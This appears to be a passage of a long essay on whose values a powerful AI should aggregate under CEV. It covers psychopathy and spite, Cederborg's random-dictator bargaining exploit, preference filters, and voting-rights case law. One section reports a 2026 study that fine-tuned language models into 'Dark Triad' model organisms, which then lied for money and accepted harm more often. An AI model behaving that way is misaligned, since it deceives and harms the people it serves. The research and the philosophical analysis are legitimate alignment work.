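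Someone replying on the same forum in May rejected his view that lasting cruelty is rare, and guessed that 5–50% of people would value others' suffering for its own sake even after gaining godlike knowledge and security. One reader instead guessed that about 1% of people have more sadism than empathy when nothing threatens them, and Habryka put the chance that Putin actively wants to torture people at about 3%. None of these figures comes from data.

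Habryka attributes much of what rulers do to their situation. A ruler who depends on a few powerful supporters has to buy them off and crush rivals to survive, whatever he would prefer. If nobody could threaten him, he could stop. Habryka also thinks the climb to power selects mostly for competence. In another comment, he says that people have deep instincts for fairness and that scarcity has caused much of the harm in history.

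According to the May reply, people who are willing to hurt others have an advantage in gaining power. They probably do, but hurting others for gain is different from enjoying it. One reader compared this with baseball, where players have to run but loving to run is not much of an advantage. Another pointed out that Stalin and the Kim dynasty in North Korea became more brutal as the checks on them disappeared, the opposite of what one would expect from Habryka's argument. But a dictator who faces few checks may still fear a coup, so these cases do not show how complete security would affect a dictator.

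The argument from circumstances is weaker for psychopathy than for rulers in general. Someone whose callousness appeared in childhood and persists in every situation would probably not lose it just by becoming safe and rich. Habryka's appeal to an instinct for fairness is also weaker for people who may have little of that instinct.

**Indifference and sadism.** A powerful person who does not care about others might do them surprisingly little harm. Habryka gives the example of a person who wants only meat. That person has no use for an animal that can suffer, and would do better with a factory that grows muscle and fat. If some suffering were still useful for a goal, even a tiny amount of concern would make the person choose another method.

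Revenge is worse, but Habryka thinks its harm would usually be limited. Someone who hated a man could torture him forever, but the rest of the universe might still flourish. For the harm to outweigh the good, the person would have to create vast numbers of new victims. Some readers thought this likely enough to worry about, because obsessive hatred might never be satisfied. Someone whose victim was already suffering as much as possible might start making copies of him. Others said that some people enjoy domination itself and would cause suffering for its own sake. Habryka agreed that an active preference for torture would be much more dangerous, but thought it extremely rare.

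A psychopathy score is not enough to tell whether someone is spiteful or indifferent, because a callous man may not care whether strangers suffer or flourish. The spiteful man in the flood-shelter example does care. But indifference could also waste the future. One reader imagined a selfish ruler who left most of the universe unused and kept a small group of people who lived and died at his whim.

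Cruel wishes may also come from beliefs about justice. In the survey described in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, some respondents in every country wanted people to create hell if it did not exist. Learning that there is no hell would not by itself change this wish, since the question already assumed that hell did not exist. Learning more about why people do wrong might change it, but the survey cannot show whether it would.

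People might lock in their current values instead of reflecting on them. Habryka thinks a capable ruler is unlikely to do this, because he would want more intelligence and better information, and would have to work hard to stay the same for thousands of years. Several readers replied that a person can become much smarter without reconsidering what he wants. His present values give him a reason to protect them, because a future self with different values would pursue something else. A man consumed by hatred, for example, might foresee that reflection would soften him and arrange to reflect only in ways that would leave his hatred intact.

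According to the May reply, which resembles the objection to the pill, good people given the power to change themselves would use it to stay good, while people who do not care about others would see no reason to start. A more optimistic reader answered that few people would want to freeze their own minds, and that indifferent people might gradually become less angry and defensive in a life without threats.

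CEV avoids part of this problem because it is based on what people would want if they reflected, even if they would never choose to reflect. But Yudkowsky also defines a person's extrapolation as counting only the desires that the person would want counted. A man who regarded compassion as a weakness could therefore have his own traces of compassion left out.

The May reply also argues that one person's reflection could have opposite results depending on what changes first. Its example is Hitler gaining both complete knowledge and complete control over his own mind. If knowledge came first, he might learn that Jews had not caused what he blamed them for, and give up his antisemitism. If control came first, he might worry that learning would change him, and make his Nazi ideals permanent before he learned anything.

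One reader objected that if Hitler hated Jews only because of what he thought they had done, he would have no reason to make the hatred permanent, since that would serve none of his deeper goals. This is true of a perfectly rational person, but someone only partway through extrapolation may not be one, and he might also have come to hate for its own sake.

Another reader replied that CEV is meant to consider all possible paths. If they lead to different results, the person's wishes have a large spread, and the AI should act only on what the paths have in common. This prevents the AI from choosing an arbitrary path, but CEV then gives no guidance wherever the order matters. Designers could instead require that knowledge always come before self-modification. The result would then depend partly on their decision, and Seth Baum says the same of any measurement of people's values.

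### What evidence could help

Nobody can observe ideal reflection, but researchers could test several claims in this dispute, and the pill argument is the easiest to start with. They could ask people with measured psychopathic traits whether they would take the pill and why, and ask other people about a pill with the opposite effect. If they surveyed prisoners, they would have to ensure that the answers could not affect anyone's release. A refusal would count against the idea that everyone shares a moral frame, while an acceptance would support it only if the reason involved other people.

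A longer experiment could test whether reflection narrows moral differences. People high and low in psychopathy could answer the CNI model's dilemmas, spend several weeks learning relevant facts and discussing arguments, and then answer new dilemmas. If the gap in their sensitivity to norms shrank more than it did in a group that had no discussions, that would be some evidence of convergence. But participants might have learned only which answers people approve of. Researchers should therefore also measure private choices that cost real money, as Hu and colleagues did with donations.

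The dispute about sadism needs different evidence. Researchers could ask people who enjoy having power over others to choose between a real opponent and a convincing simulated one that feels nothing. If they are equally happy with the simulation, they probably want an experience rather than another person's suffering. Habryka also suggested surveying people on whether they would want to keep false beliefs, which would help show how many might resist learning the truth.

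A few weeks of discussion are a poor substitute for the centuries of thought that extrapolation involves, and no experiment can give people control of a galaxy, where Carlsmith expects their values to differ most. It is easier to study on a small scale whether the order of reflection matters. Researchers could give everyone the same facts and arguments in random orders and measure their values again a year later. If the order still made a difference, even one person's reflection might have no single result for an AI to find.

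## Including everyone with equal weight

If some moral differences would survive reflection, designers still have to decide whose values count. The simplest policy counts every living person's values equally. Ruth, Daniel and the spiteful man in the flood-shelter example would then all help decide what the AI does.

### The case for counting everyone

A powerful AI system would affect everyone's future, and people with unusual consciences have as much at stake as anyone else. Arbital says that developers who extrapolated only their friends' wishes would be "jerks to everyone else". It also includes young children and isolated tribes who have never heard of AI, because they will live in the future the AI shapes and because ignoring the powerless seems especially unfair.

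Counting everyone also means that nobody has to judge which minds are normal, a judgment that is easy to get wrong. A thought experiment on Arbital has the ancient Greeks giving an AI their own values, including a love of glorious death in battle. If they had counted only people with a normal attitude to battle, they would have left out the people most likely to object.

Equal inclusion may also give people less reason to fight over whose wishes the AI follows. Suppose Alice wants it to follow her extrapolated wishes rather than Bob's. Carol and Dennis have no reason to support her unless they expect her wishes to be closer to theirs. Counting everybody is an obvious compromise, and people can accept it before anyone knows the result. Arbital compares people who do so to two scientists who disagree about the mass of an electron but agree on how to measure it.

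A reader of the Arbital page doubted that this compromise is so obvious. A rich person might propose weighting people by their present influence, and a traditionalist might want to count the dead. Equal weights would also reduce the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator involved in AI, which seems unlikely to keep them cooperating. This is a good objection to the practical argument, but it doesn't weaken the argument from fairness or justify giving people with atypical moral psychologies less weight than others.

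Arbital's treatment of animals shows how much the case for inclusion depends on politics. It leaves out other mammals partly because their extrapolated wishes might be very strange, but some people's wishes might be strange too. Arbital admits that the same reasoning would let an AI's developers leave out everyone except themselves. It therefore relies on another difference: animals do not support the project and will not get angry if someone seizes control of it. People with atypical moral psychologies can support the project and can get angry if someone seizes it, so this reason for leaving animals out does not apply to them.

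### Equal votes and equal bargaining power

Giving everyone equal weight does not settle how to combine their values. Under simple majority rule, a 51% majority that agreed on everything could have an AI torment the other 49%, even if it cared only slightly about doing so. In ordinary politics, the minority could resist, and a majority that barely cared would not risk a civil war, but a majority with a superintelligent AI would face no such risk.

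Arbital instead suggests a parliament, an idea the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in 2009 for a person torn between several ethical theories. Each theory would send delegates to bargain and vote. In the version for CEV, which aims at humanity's extrapolated wishes, each person has a delegate. The delegates must bargain as if a randomly drawn ballot would decide the outcome, although nobody draws one. This assumption is called a random-dictator baseline.

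The baseline gives small groups something to bargain with. According to Arbital, a few people who strongly oppose animal suffering could probably prevent it, because most others would gain little from hurting animals. The 8% who refused the cruel company's money in the youth-club example would also do better here than under a pooled reward, which gives almost no weight to how strongly they feel.

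### How 1% could take everything

Thomas Cederborg (2023), in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, showed that this rule rewards people who want to harm others. In a note added to Arbital that year, Yudkowsky illustrated the problem with round numbers. Suppose that 99% of people want a good future, which is worth 1 to each of them, and that getting nothing is worth 0. The other 1% want to create hell for everyone but themselves, and hell is 100 times as bad as the good future is good. If a random person decided, the 99% could expect

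0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01

Their delegates would therefore prefer any certain outcome worth more than −0.01. They would even accept an outcome worth 0, in which the 1% take all the resources in return for not creating hell. The calculation compares only how good and how bad things could be for the same person, so it does not require comparing utility between people.

If s is the share of spiteful people and hell is H times as bad as the good future is good, the expected value for everyone else is (1 − s) − s × H, which is negative when H is greater than (1 − s)/s.

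| Share of spiteful people | How many times as bad hell must be |
|---|---|
| 10% | More than 9 |
| 1% | More than 99 |
| 0.1% | More than 999 |
| One in a million | More than 999,999 |

The deal also has to appeal to the 1%. People who wanted the resources as well as the suffering might take it. Someone who only wanted the others to do badly would accept only an outcome worth −0.01 or less to the others.

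In Cederborg's own example, which is worse, a few fanatics want an AI to punish all heretics as severely as it can, but would settle for a lesser punishment if it were certain. Suppose the fanatics are 1% of the population, and the heretics value the maximum punishment at −1,000,000 and the lesser one at −1,000. A random ballot is then worth about −9,999 to the heretics, so their delegates would vote for the lesser punishment, which is still torture, to avoid a ballot that would never be held.

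Yudkowsky accepted the objection. He wrote that it was "more-than-sufficient reason" to avoid the random-dictator baseline, and that anyone who could not reliably notice such a problem, possibly including himself, was not smart enough to implement CEV.

### Why indifference does not give the same power

Suppose the 1% are indifferent instead of spiteful. If one of them decided, that person would take everything and leave the others with nothing, which is worth 0 to them. The others could then expect 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99 from the lottery, so they would give up at most 1% of the good future's value to avoid it, compared with 101% when the 1% are spiteful.

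Psychopathy therefore does not reliably predict who would gain power under this rule. A man who feels nothing for strangers has no threat to make unless he also wants them to suffer. Pretending to be spiteful would not help him, because his delegate represents what he really wants. Yudkowsky mentions one exception, which is that people without ill will could gain the same leverage if what they wanted happened to be terrible for everyone else.

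Indifferent people can still do great harm if there are enough of them. Arbital calls this the "selfish bastards" problem. Suppose 90% of people would, even after reflection, happily create and enslave artificial people, and would gain so much from it that the minority could not bargain them out of it. As a safeguard, Arbital suggests approving or rejecting the result according to the extrapolated wishes of the project's contributors. This might protect the artificial people, but it also gives the contributors more power than everyone else.

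### Would a limit on utility help?

One reader replied to Cederborg that people's utilities have limits. If the lesser punishment is already close to the worst possible outcome, the maximum punishment cannot be much worse, and the threat stops working. The arithmetic supports this reply. With 1% fanatics, the heretics would accept a guaranteed punishment worth −L only if the maximum punishment were worth less than −(100L + 99), which is more than 100 times as bad as the punishment they accepted.

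Cederborg answered that it could be, because the lesser punishment has to be something a person can understand, whereas a superintelligent AI could spend vast resources inventing something worse for each heretic. He conceded that heretics who saw little difference between the two punishments would refuse the deal. He also rejected a comparison with Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which someone extracts money by threatening an enormous but absurdly unlikely harm. He argued that a one-in-a-hundred chance is not absurdly small.

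A limit on utility makes Cederborg's outcome much less likely, but it reduces the advantage of spite without removing it. If hell is just 10 times as bad as the good future is good, the others can expect 0.99 − 0.10 = 0.89 of the good future's value, so they would still give up 11% of it. If hell is 50 times as bad, they would give up 51%. Cederborg makes the same point with a man who would drop his demand for punishment in return for extra resources, and who would get more of them the more harm he wanted to do.

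Another reader thought that fanatics were too rare to matter, but even rare fanatics can matter because the threat depends on their share multiplied by the harm they want. The reader also suggested that future minds might be designed to feel happiness as intensely as suffering. That would help a lot. If hell were only as bad as heaven is good, 1% of people could extract just 2% of the good future's value.

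### Other ways to combine values

Dropping the random-dictator baseline would take away the fanatics' advantage but restore the majority's power to do anything it liked, and other rules give power to different people.

One rule adds up everyone's utilities after rescaling them so that each person's have a variance of 1 across all possible outcomes. Suppose there are a million outcomes, and an ordinary person finds half of them good and half bad. After rescaling, the gap between good and bad is 2. A man who accepts exactly one outcome and finds all the others equally worthless has a gap of about 1,000, so his extreme rigidity could let him outvote almost 500 ordinary people, even if he isn't spiteful. The number of people he could outvote grows with the number of outcomes, and a powerful AI could arrange the world in far more than a million ways.

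Another rule lets the AI act only if the result makes someone better off and nobody worse off, each judged by their own standards. A reader illustrated it with nine heretics, one fanatic and 20 cakes. The heretics want cake and no torture. The fanatic wants cake, would like the heretics to suffer, and resents every cake they get. If the fanatic gets eleven cakes and each heretic gets one, the fanatic gains 11 − 9 = 2 and each heretic gains 1. Everyone is better off and nobody suffers, though the division is unfair.

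Cederborg doubts that this would work with billions of people. At least one of them would probably rather have no AI than one that let heretics go unpunished. Because the rule protects everyone from torture by giving each person a veto, that person could block everything the AI might do. The reader thought a total block was possible but only 20% likely, partly because such views might not survive extrapolation.

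### A say over wishes about oneself

Cederborg thinks these failures share a cause. An AI that combines the wishes of billions of people adopts wishes about each person, such as a wish that Steve suffer, and Steve has almost no influence over which wishes about him it adopts. Cederborg proposes that a wish about Steve should count only if it expresses concern for his well-being or if he approves of counting it. The same rule would protect everyone else whose values the AI combines.

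The fanatics' wish to punish heretics fails both tests. The fanatics' delegates could no longer vote for the maximum punishment, so the heretics would have no reason to accept the lesser one. The fanatics would still vote on everything else. The economist John Harsanyi also proposed excluding antisocial preferences, but under Cederborg's rule, the person a preference is about has a say in whether it counts.

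The rule would also protect atypical people from the majority. Cederborg imagines a man named Dave who likes cracking his knuckles, while everybody else wants an AI to change him so that he no longer does. An AI that does what the group wants would change Dave, but one that follows Cederborg's rule would leave him alone. An autistic adult whose neighbours would like him to be less odd is in a similar position.

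His protection is weaker if the neighbours mean well. A wish needs to meet only one of the two conditions, so one that expresses concern for his well-being counts even if he objects. The wishes of parents who sincerely believe that their adult son would be happier as a neurotypical person could pass this test. So could those of a fanatic who believed that punishment would save a heretic's soul, unless designers defined well-being to exclude this. Requiring consent for every wish would prevent such cases, but the AI would then have to ignore other people's concern for anyone who refused help.

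Designers would also have to decide when a wish is about someone. A person might say he has no wishes about heretics and only wants the world's most powerful AI to be ethical, by which he means punishing heretics. The rule as written also covers only the people whose values the AI combines, so it would not clearly exclude a sadist's wish to create new minds and torment them. Cederborg thinks a safe target must give each person some influence over wishes about them, but that this is far from sufficient.

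### How common are spiteful wishes?

The size of the threat depends partly on how many people want others to suffer. Buckels, Jones and Paulhus (2013) observe that most people feel distress after hurting an innocent person, but some find cruelty pleasurable or exciting. Surveys suggest that milder forms of ill will are fairly common.

More than 37,000 people in over 30 countries answered a 16-item questionnaire on callous and cruel attitudes. Nearly 17% agreed or strongly agreed that they would like to make some people suffer, even if it meant going to hell with them. About 21% said they would take a punch if someone they disliked received two. In a large German survey in 2021, about 12% said they take revenge when they suffer a serious wrong.

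These answers are weak evidence of what people would ask an AI to do. Some respondents were probably exaggerating or joking, although others may have hidden their ill will. The wording also does not distinguish a grudge against a violent former partner from enjoyment of other people's suffering. On another item, about 12% disagreed that hurting people would make them very uncomfortable, but this is closer to indifference than to spite. Adding this group to the others would overstate how many people are spiteful.

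The survey on eternal punishment in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* is more relevant because it asked about creating a hell. The researchers kept only 1,084 of 2,980 participants after removing people who failed attention checks, admitted answering dishonestly or gave inconsistent answers. Inattention probably does not explain the main result. To be counted, a participant had to choose "forever" from 11 options and meet two other conditions, so fewer than one in eleven people clicking at random would qualify. The share who met all the conditions also stayed about the same when the researchers put the excluded participants back in.

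Even accurate survey figures could not just replace s in the formula, because the result also depends on whom people want to hurt. Suppose that 12% of people want eternal torment for 1% of humanity, and that hell is again 100 times as bad as the good future is good. If each of them picked victims at random, any given person would face a 0.12% chance of hell under the random-dictator baseline, for an expected value of about 0.88. If they all picked the same 1%, each victim would face a 12% chance, for an expected value of about −11. A widely hated group would therefore have to concede far more than anyone else. People known for cruelty or lack of remorse could easily be in that group, so a rule that rewards spite might treat some psychopathic people especially badly.

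### Including everyone in the training data

Equal inclusion can also mean letting everyone supply training data. Developers might worry that judgments from callous or manipulative people would make a model callous or manipulative too. Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) tested an extreme version of this worry in *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*. A model organism here is an AI model that researchers deliberately make misbehave to study it.

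They first studied 318 people recruited online. Participants completed questionnaires on empathy and the Dark Triad traits, including Machiavellianism (a tendency to manipulate others strategically). They also responded to moral dilemmas, played gambling games, and decided whether to lie to another player for money.

Low empathy, together with sex and age, accounted for about 54% of the variation in psychopathy scores, and the strongest single predictor was pleasure at other people's pain. Adding answers to the dilemmas and lies for money did not improve the prediction. The same method predicted narcissism less accurately than giving everyone the average score. Lulla and colleagues call pleasure at others' pain the central deficit linking the three traits, but in their network analysis a lack of compassion was more strongly connected to the other measures.

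They then trained AI models on standard personality questionnaires. Each training example paired a questionnaire statement with the answer, "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree", that would give the highest score for the trait. The Machiavellian set had 36 statements, the narcissistic set 40 and the psychopathic set 64, although the researchers had to drop 20 of the 64 for OpenAI's models because of the company's rules. A fourth set combined all three. The researchers also made a reversed version of each set, with the answers that would give the lowest scores. They trained seven models from OpenAI, Google and Meta on each of the eight sets separately, which produced 56 trained models.

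To see whether the training had wider effects, the researchers tested the models on a different Dark Triad questionnaire, an empathy questionnaire, the dilemmas and the lying task.

| Average result | Before training | Psychopathic set | Machiavellian set | Narcissistic set | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy score (1–5) | 2.16 | 3.58 | 3.86 | 3.36 | 3.57 |
| Machiavellianism score (1–5) | 2.73 | 3.96 | 4.22 | 3.81 | 3.99 |
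| Accepted harm with a better overall result | 50% | 71% | 71% | 68% | 72% |
| Accepted harm without a better overall result | 22% | 50% | 54% | 40% | 44% |
| Selfish lies, out of 3 | 1.03 | 1.53 | 1.43 | 1.62 | 1.44 |

The training clearly affected more than the models' answers to the questionnaires it used. None of the examples told the models to lie or to approve of harm in a dilemma, yet the models did both more often. Training on the reversed answers lowered the Dark Triad scores, so the increase was not just a side effect of training on a few short answers.

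The traits did not stay separate, however. The models trained on the Machiavellian set scored higher for psychopathy than those trained on the psychopathic set. The models may have learned to play a generally bad character instead of three distinct personalities.

The models mirror antisocial people less closely than Lulla and colleagues argue. Training on the psychopathic set lowered D (aversion to harm) from 0.69 to 0.37 and U (concern for results) from 0.27 to 0.20, calculated with the formulas from Wu and colleagues' study of dilemmas. People high in psychopathy show a broadly similar pattern. But the trained models also changed markedly on both the dilemmas and the lying task, and neither helped to identify psychopathy in Lulla and colleagues' human sample. The models could be imitating a popular idea of a psychopath.

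The tests also have practical limits. The models chose numbers or yes-or-no answers, so the results do not show how they would treat a user in conversation. Training on such short answers damaged their ability to follow instructions, and all seven models were well behind the leading models of late 2026.

The study provides little evidence about ordinary training data, in which people with dark traits are a small minority. Every example in a "dark" set pointed in the same direction, and no other data contradicted it. Suppose instead that 1.2% of annotators are high in psychopathy, that each annotator contributes equally to 100,000 comparisons, and that those high in psychopathy make an unusual choice one time in ten. They would contribute about 120 unusual choices, more than three times the 36 examples that changed a model's behavior. But there would be more than 800 ordinary comparisons for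 each unusual one, and pooling them all into one score can almost erase the minority's influence.

Whether such choices have any effect may depend on their number, their share of the data or how clearly they suggest a type of character. Researchers could find out by mixing the questionnaire answers into ordinary comparisons at 1%, 5% and 20% of the data and repeating the tests. They should also try answers from real people high in psychopathy, few of whom would give the most extreme response to all 64 statements.

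## Excluding people, or excluding some of their preferences

Including everyone equally gives spiteful people influence, and under some rules a great deal of it. Designers could exclude a class of people, such as everyone who scores above a cut-off for psychopathy. They could exclude a kind of preference, such as a wish for someone to suffer, no matter who holds it. Or they could exclude only people whose extrapolated selves would disregard everyone else.

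These policies would affect different people. Daniel, the annotator with little empathy, does not want to hurt anybody, so a ban on spiteful preferences would not affect him, but he might lose his say if designers excluded callous people. The spiteful man in the flood-shelter example might have an unremarkable psychopathy score, in which case he would keep his say under that rule. A ban on spiteful preferences would remove one of his wishes and leave the rest. A test of extrapolated selves could exclude either man or neither, depending on how reflection changed them.

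### Should "very bad people" have a say?

Seth Baum asks whether "antisocial psychopaths" should have standing, and gives Hitler, bin Laden, serial killers and rapists as examples. Such people might teach self-driving cars to drive dangerously. Baum sees a possible case for excluding them, and compares it with the way some democracies bar convicted felons from voting. He also cites Bostrom's worry that large parts of humanity might have evil preferences, in which case an AI that included them could do horrific things. Even a small system can go wrong if it learns from everyone who talks to it. Twitter users quickly taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to be obscene.

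Baum objects that designers who exclude antisocial people have to define who counts as antisocial. The philosopher Michel Foucault documented how much ideas of madness have changed over the centuries, and Baum concludes that today's ideas are not necessarily correct. American psychiatrists, for example, classified homosexuality as a mental disorder until 1973. A powerful AI might keep applying a definition long after people had recognized it as a mistake.

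Baum's examples also group together people whom no single test would identify. Serial killers have committed crimes, but someone with psychopathic traits may never have broken the law. Bin Laden's violence served a doctrine, so a psychopathy test might have missed him. The comparison with felons supports excluding people for crimes they were convicted of, but not merely for lacking empathy.

### Choosing a better electorate

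A 2011 LessWrong essay by the pseudonymous Phlebas, *In favour of a selective CEV initial dynamic*, proposed extrapolating the volition of only a small group of distinguished people, and suggested Nobel Prize winners other than those who won the Peace Prize. Phlebas argued that recording billions of brains in enough detail might be impossible, that some people would refuse, and that a group with similar values would have fewer conflicting wishes, which would make the result clearer. Phlebas also expected people who had dedicated their lives to science to become kind on reflection more reliably than humanity in general. Phlebas thought that losing a say hardly matters compared with all the happiness and suffering at stake.

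Readers doubted that Nobel laureates are unusually good people, since the prize rewards discoveries, not character. One reader called the laureates "highly abnormal", and not only in intelligence. Another suggested choosing people by lottery, which would solve most of the practical problems without favoring anyone. Phlebas's proposal would replace a mostly typical population with a tiny atypical one, selected for a trait that may have little to do with morality.

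Phlebas opposed extrapolating the values of just one person, who might be a psychopath, and argued that the risk falls as the group grows. This is true if the majority decides. If 1.2% of people are psychopathic, a random group of 1,000 has practically no chance of a psychopathic majority, though it will almost certainly include some psychopathic people, probably about a dozen. A larger group is also more likely to include someone spiteful, so adding people does not make the result safer under a rule that rewards threats.

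The essay also considers what should happen if al-Qaeda's programmers built the AI. Phlebas would want them to extrapolate all of humanity rather than people they admired, but was willing to trust personal judgment in preferring Nobel laureates. The al-Qaeda programmers would presumably be just as confident in their own choice. If every designer may select the people they consider best, the outcome for everyone else depends on which designer builds the AI first.

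Another argument for extrapolating a smaller group is that it cannot do any harm. If everyone would reach the same values on reflection, leaving people out changes nothing. If they would not, including vengeful people could make the result worse. But in the second case, the result depends on who selects the group and whether they can recognize the people who would make it worse.

### Voting rights and disability

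Democracies have also excluded people from voting because of their mental condition. The European Court of Human Rights heard a challenge to this practice in *Alajos Kiss v. Hungary* (2010). Kiss had manic depression, and in 2005 a Hungarian court placed him under partial guardianship, noting that he looked after himself adequately but sometimes wasted money and was occasionally aggressive. Hungary's constitution denied the vote to everyone under guardianship, so Kiss could not vote in the 2006 elections, although nobody had examined whether he was capable of voting.

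The judges ruled unanimously that Hungary could not bar everyone under partial guardianship from voting without evaluating each person. They accepted that a state may try to limit voting to people who can assess the consequences of their decisions. But they called treating people with intellectual or mental disabilities as a single class "a questionable classification", and required very weighty reasons for restricting the rights of a group that has faced discrimination in the past. The ban covered 0.75% of Hungarians of voting age, which the judges considered a significant number. If 1.2% of people are psychopathic, a ban on them would cover a larger share.

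In 2013, the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities went further in a case that Zsolt Bujdosó and five others brought against Hungary. According to UN Geneva (2013), the committee found that excluding someone from voting because of a "perceived or actual psychosocial or intellectual disability" is discrimination, even after an individual assessment.

The European judges have not adopted this position. In *Caamaño Valle v. Spain* (2021), they upheld the exclusion from voting of a young woman whose intellectual ability a Spanish court had compared to that of a child aged six to eight. The Spanish judge who excluded her stressed that she was easily influenced and unaware of the consequences of voting, rather than any lack of political knowledge. Spain had already abolished such exclusions in 2018. In *Strøbye and Rosenlind v. Denmark* (2021), the European judges did not require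 an individual assessment of the capacity to vote, but in *Anatoliy Marinov v. Bulgaria* they again ruled against an automatic ban.

Individual assessment can still exclude most of a group. After the Kiss ruling, Hungary made its courts decide each case separately. The Council of Europe's *Alajos Kiss v. Hungary* reports that 23% of the people placed under partial guardianship in 2013 and 2014 kept the right to vote.

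All these cases concern whether people can make a choice, not whether they want the wrong things. Most people high in psychopathy understand what a vote does and would pass a test of capacity. The European guidelines cited in the Kiss ruling allow states to exclude someone only by a court decision, and only for mental incapacity or a conviction for a serious offence, so a lack of empathy is not sufficient grounds. A supporter of exclusion could reply that a superintelligent AI is far more dangerous than an elected government, so the rules for choosing its values should be stricter. But the AI's power also makes losing a say more serious for the person excluded.

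The Kiss case also weakens the argument that assessing people individually would take too much effort. Hungary compared people under guardianship with children, whom states exclude from voting without testing each one. Kiss answered that testing every child would be an unreasonable burden, whereas judges already examined each adult they placed under guardianship. An AI that could extrapolate everybody's wishes could also assess everybody individually, so its designers could not use this argument to exclude a whole class.

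### How many people a test would wrongly exclude

Designers who still wanted to exclude psychopathic people would need a test they could give to enormous numbers of people. Suppose the test has 90% sensitivity, meaning that it flags 90% of psychopathic people, and 90% specificity, meaning that it clears 90% of everyone else. If p is the prevalence of psychopathy, then

share of flagged people who are psychopathic = 0.9p / (0.9p + 0.1 × (1 − p))

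The table gives the results for 100,000 people, using the prevalence from studies with the PCL-R (1.2%) and from all studies combined (4.5%).

| | Prevalence 1.2% | Prevalence 4.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Psychopathic people flagged | 1,080 | 4,050 |
| Psychopathic people missed | 120 | 450 |
| Other people flagged | 9,880 | 9,550 |
| Share of flagged people who are psychopathic | 10% | 30% |

At the lower prevalence, the test would wrongly exclude nine people for each one it identified correctly, because people without psychopathy are so numerous that even a small error rate among them produces many mistakes.

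A more accurate test would help, but at a prevalence of 1.2%, its specificity would have to reach 98.9% for half the people it flagged to be psychopathic, and about 99.9% for nine in ten. Designers could also exclude only people flagged by two of the less accurate tests. If the tests' errors were independent, about half of those people would be psychopathic, but two questionnaires about similar traits would probably misclassify many of the same people.

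People would also answer differently if they knew their answers decided whether they had a say. Manipulative people might lie, and the test might then exclude honest people who admitted to unflattering thoughts. A test based on sacrificial dilemmas could also flag many people with alexithymia, who reject harm less strongly than others. Alexithymia is about eight times as common as psychopathy, using the lower estimate for psychopathy.

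Even a perfect test for psychopathy would leave most cruel wishes in place. Suppose that 12% of a population, including every psychopathic person, want some people to suffer forever. That figure is close to the lowest national rates in the survey on eternal punishment. Excluding the 1.2% of the population who are psychopathic would remove only a tenth of the people with this wish.

### Harsanyi's and Dworkin's filters

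Designers could instead exclude cruel wishes directly, without deciding who counts as a psychopath. This is called "laundering" preferences, which means removing the unacceptable ones before adding up the rest. Philosophers and economists developed the idea to repair forms of utilitarianism that aim to satisfy people's preferences as much as possible. The philosopher Robert Goodin points out in *Laundering preferences* that if only the amount of satisfaction matters, nothing distinguishes feeding a starving person from indulging a sadist. *Repugnant Desires and the Two-Tier Conception of Utility* (2009) describes the same problem for theories that aim at pleasure.

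In an essay in Sen and Williams's *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982), John Harsanyi proposed a narrow filter on preferences. He thought that a person's own preferences determine what is good for that person, but he refused to count preferences that come from sadism, envy, resentment or malice. On his view, we care about satisfying people's preferences out of goodwill towards them, and goodwill towards one person does not require us to help that person hurt another. A spiteful man remains a member of the moral community, and his wishes for food, safety and friendship count in full, but his hostile wishes are excluded.

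In the 1970s, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected to counting a much wider range of preferences. He distinguished personal preferences, about what people themselves get or do, from external preferences, about what other people get or do. He argued that counting external preferences, even kind ones, makes a person's share depend on what others think of that person.

Suppose a town of 100 people chooses between a swimming pool and a theater. Forty want to swim and 45 want to see plays. The other 15 would use neither, but they admire athletes and vote for the pool. If every preference counts, the pool wins 55 to 45. If only personal preferences count, the theater wins 45 to 40. Counting every preference effectively gives the swimmers extra votes because other people admire them.

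This kind of double counting could hurt people with few friends. Suppose each person's wish for their own happiness has a weight of 1, and each relative's wish for that person's happiness has a weight of 0.5. The happiness of a child with ten loving relatives then has a total weight of 6, while a friendless man's has a weight of 1. A callous man who had driven everyone away would be at a disadvantage even if nobody wished him harm, and so would a lonely autistic adult who had done nothing to deserve it.

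The two filters treat people with unusual moral psychologies very differently.

| Wish | Harsanyi's filter | Dworkin's filter |
|---|---|---|
| A sadist wants a stranger to suffer | Excluded | Excluded |
| A kidney donor wants a stranger to live | Counted | Excluded |
| Ruth, who is unusually scrupulous, wants other people to stop telling polite lies | Counted | Excluded |
| Daniel wants more money and does not care who loses it | Counted | Counted |

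Dworkin's filter would remove much of what an extraordinary altruist cares about but leave a selfish person's wishes intact. Harsanyi's would keep the altruist's wishes, but it would also keep the advantage that popular people get from having others wish them well. In later work, Harsanyi favored excluding all external preferences. Cederborg's rule also filters out wishes about other people, unless the person concerned allows them to count.

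Some preferences are hard to classify because they are personal but based on external preferences. *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang, 2000) discusses these separately. For instance, a man might complain that his autistic neighbor's rocking spoils his enjoyment of his own garden. His complaint concerns his own life, but the rocking might not bother him if he respected autistic people. Designers who asked only whom a preference was about would count his.

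Harsanyi's filter requires knowing people's motives, which their choices often do not reveal, as with the spiteful man and the impartial woman in the flood-shelter example. Researchers can detect some ill will in the laboratory. Edge's *Antisocial Preferences* describes money-burning games, which test whether people will destroy a stranger's money even at a cost to themselves. Someone who pays to do so is clearly not acting for profit.

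*Antisocial Preferences* distinguishes spite from punishing people who violate social norms, but ordinary life seldom allows such a clean test, because someone can have both motives. A woman who wants her attacker in prison may feel hatred as well as a sense of justice. Designers who excluded every wish that contained some hatred would ignore her wish, but if they accepted every wish that someone described as justice, they would have to count a fanatic's demand that heretics be burned.

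### Bringing ethics back in

Filtering preferences requires the moral judgments that many people hoped to avoid by consulting everyone. Yudkowsky proposed CEV partly because he thought programmers did not deserve more say than anyone else. A programmer who excludes malice but counts a desire for punishment, or who gives no weight to concern for strangers, takes a moral position that others reject. A fanatic could correctly complain that the designers built the filter to defeat him. A critic could also ask why designers who trust their own ethics enough to remove some wishes need to consult anyone about the rest.

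Counting every wish equally is also a moral position, because it gives a sadist's pleasure the same claim as a hungry person's wish for food. Designers can reasonably be certain that torturing people for fun is bad while remaining unsure whether a promise to a friend matters more than a dozen strangers' needs. They can exclude the wish to torture and still ask everybody about promises. This argument for excluding preferences works best when designers exclude few of them, because the more they exclude, the more moral questions they answer themselves.

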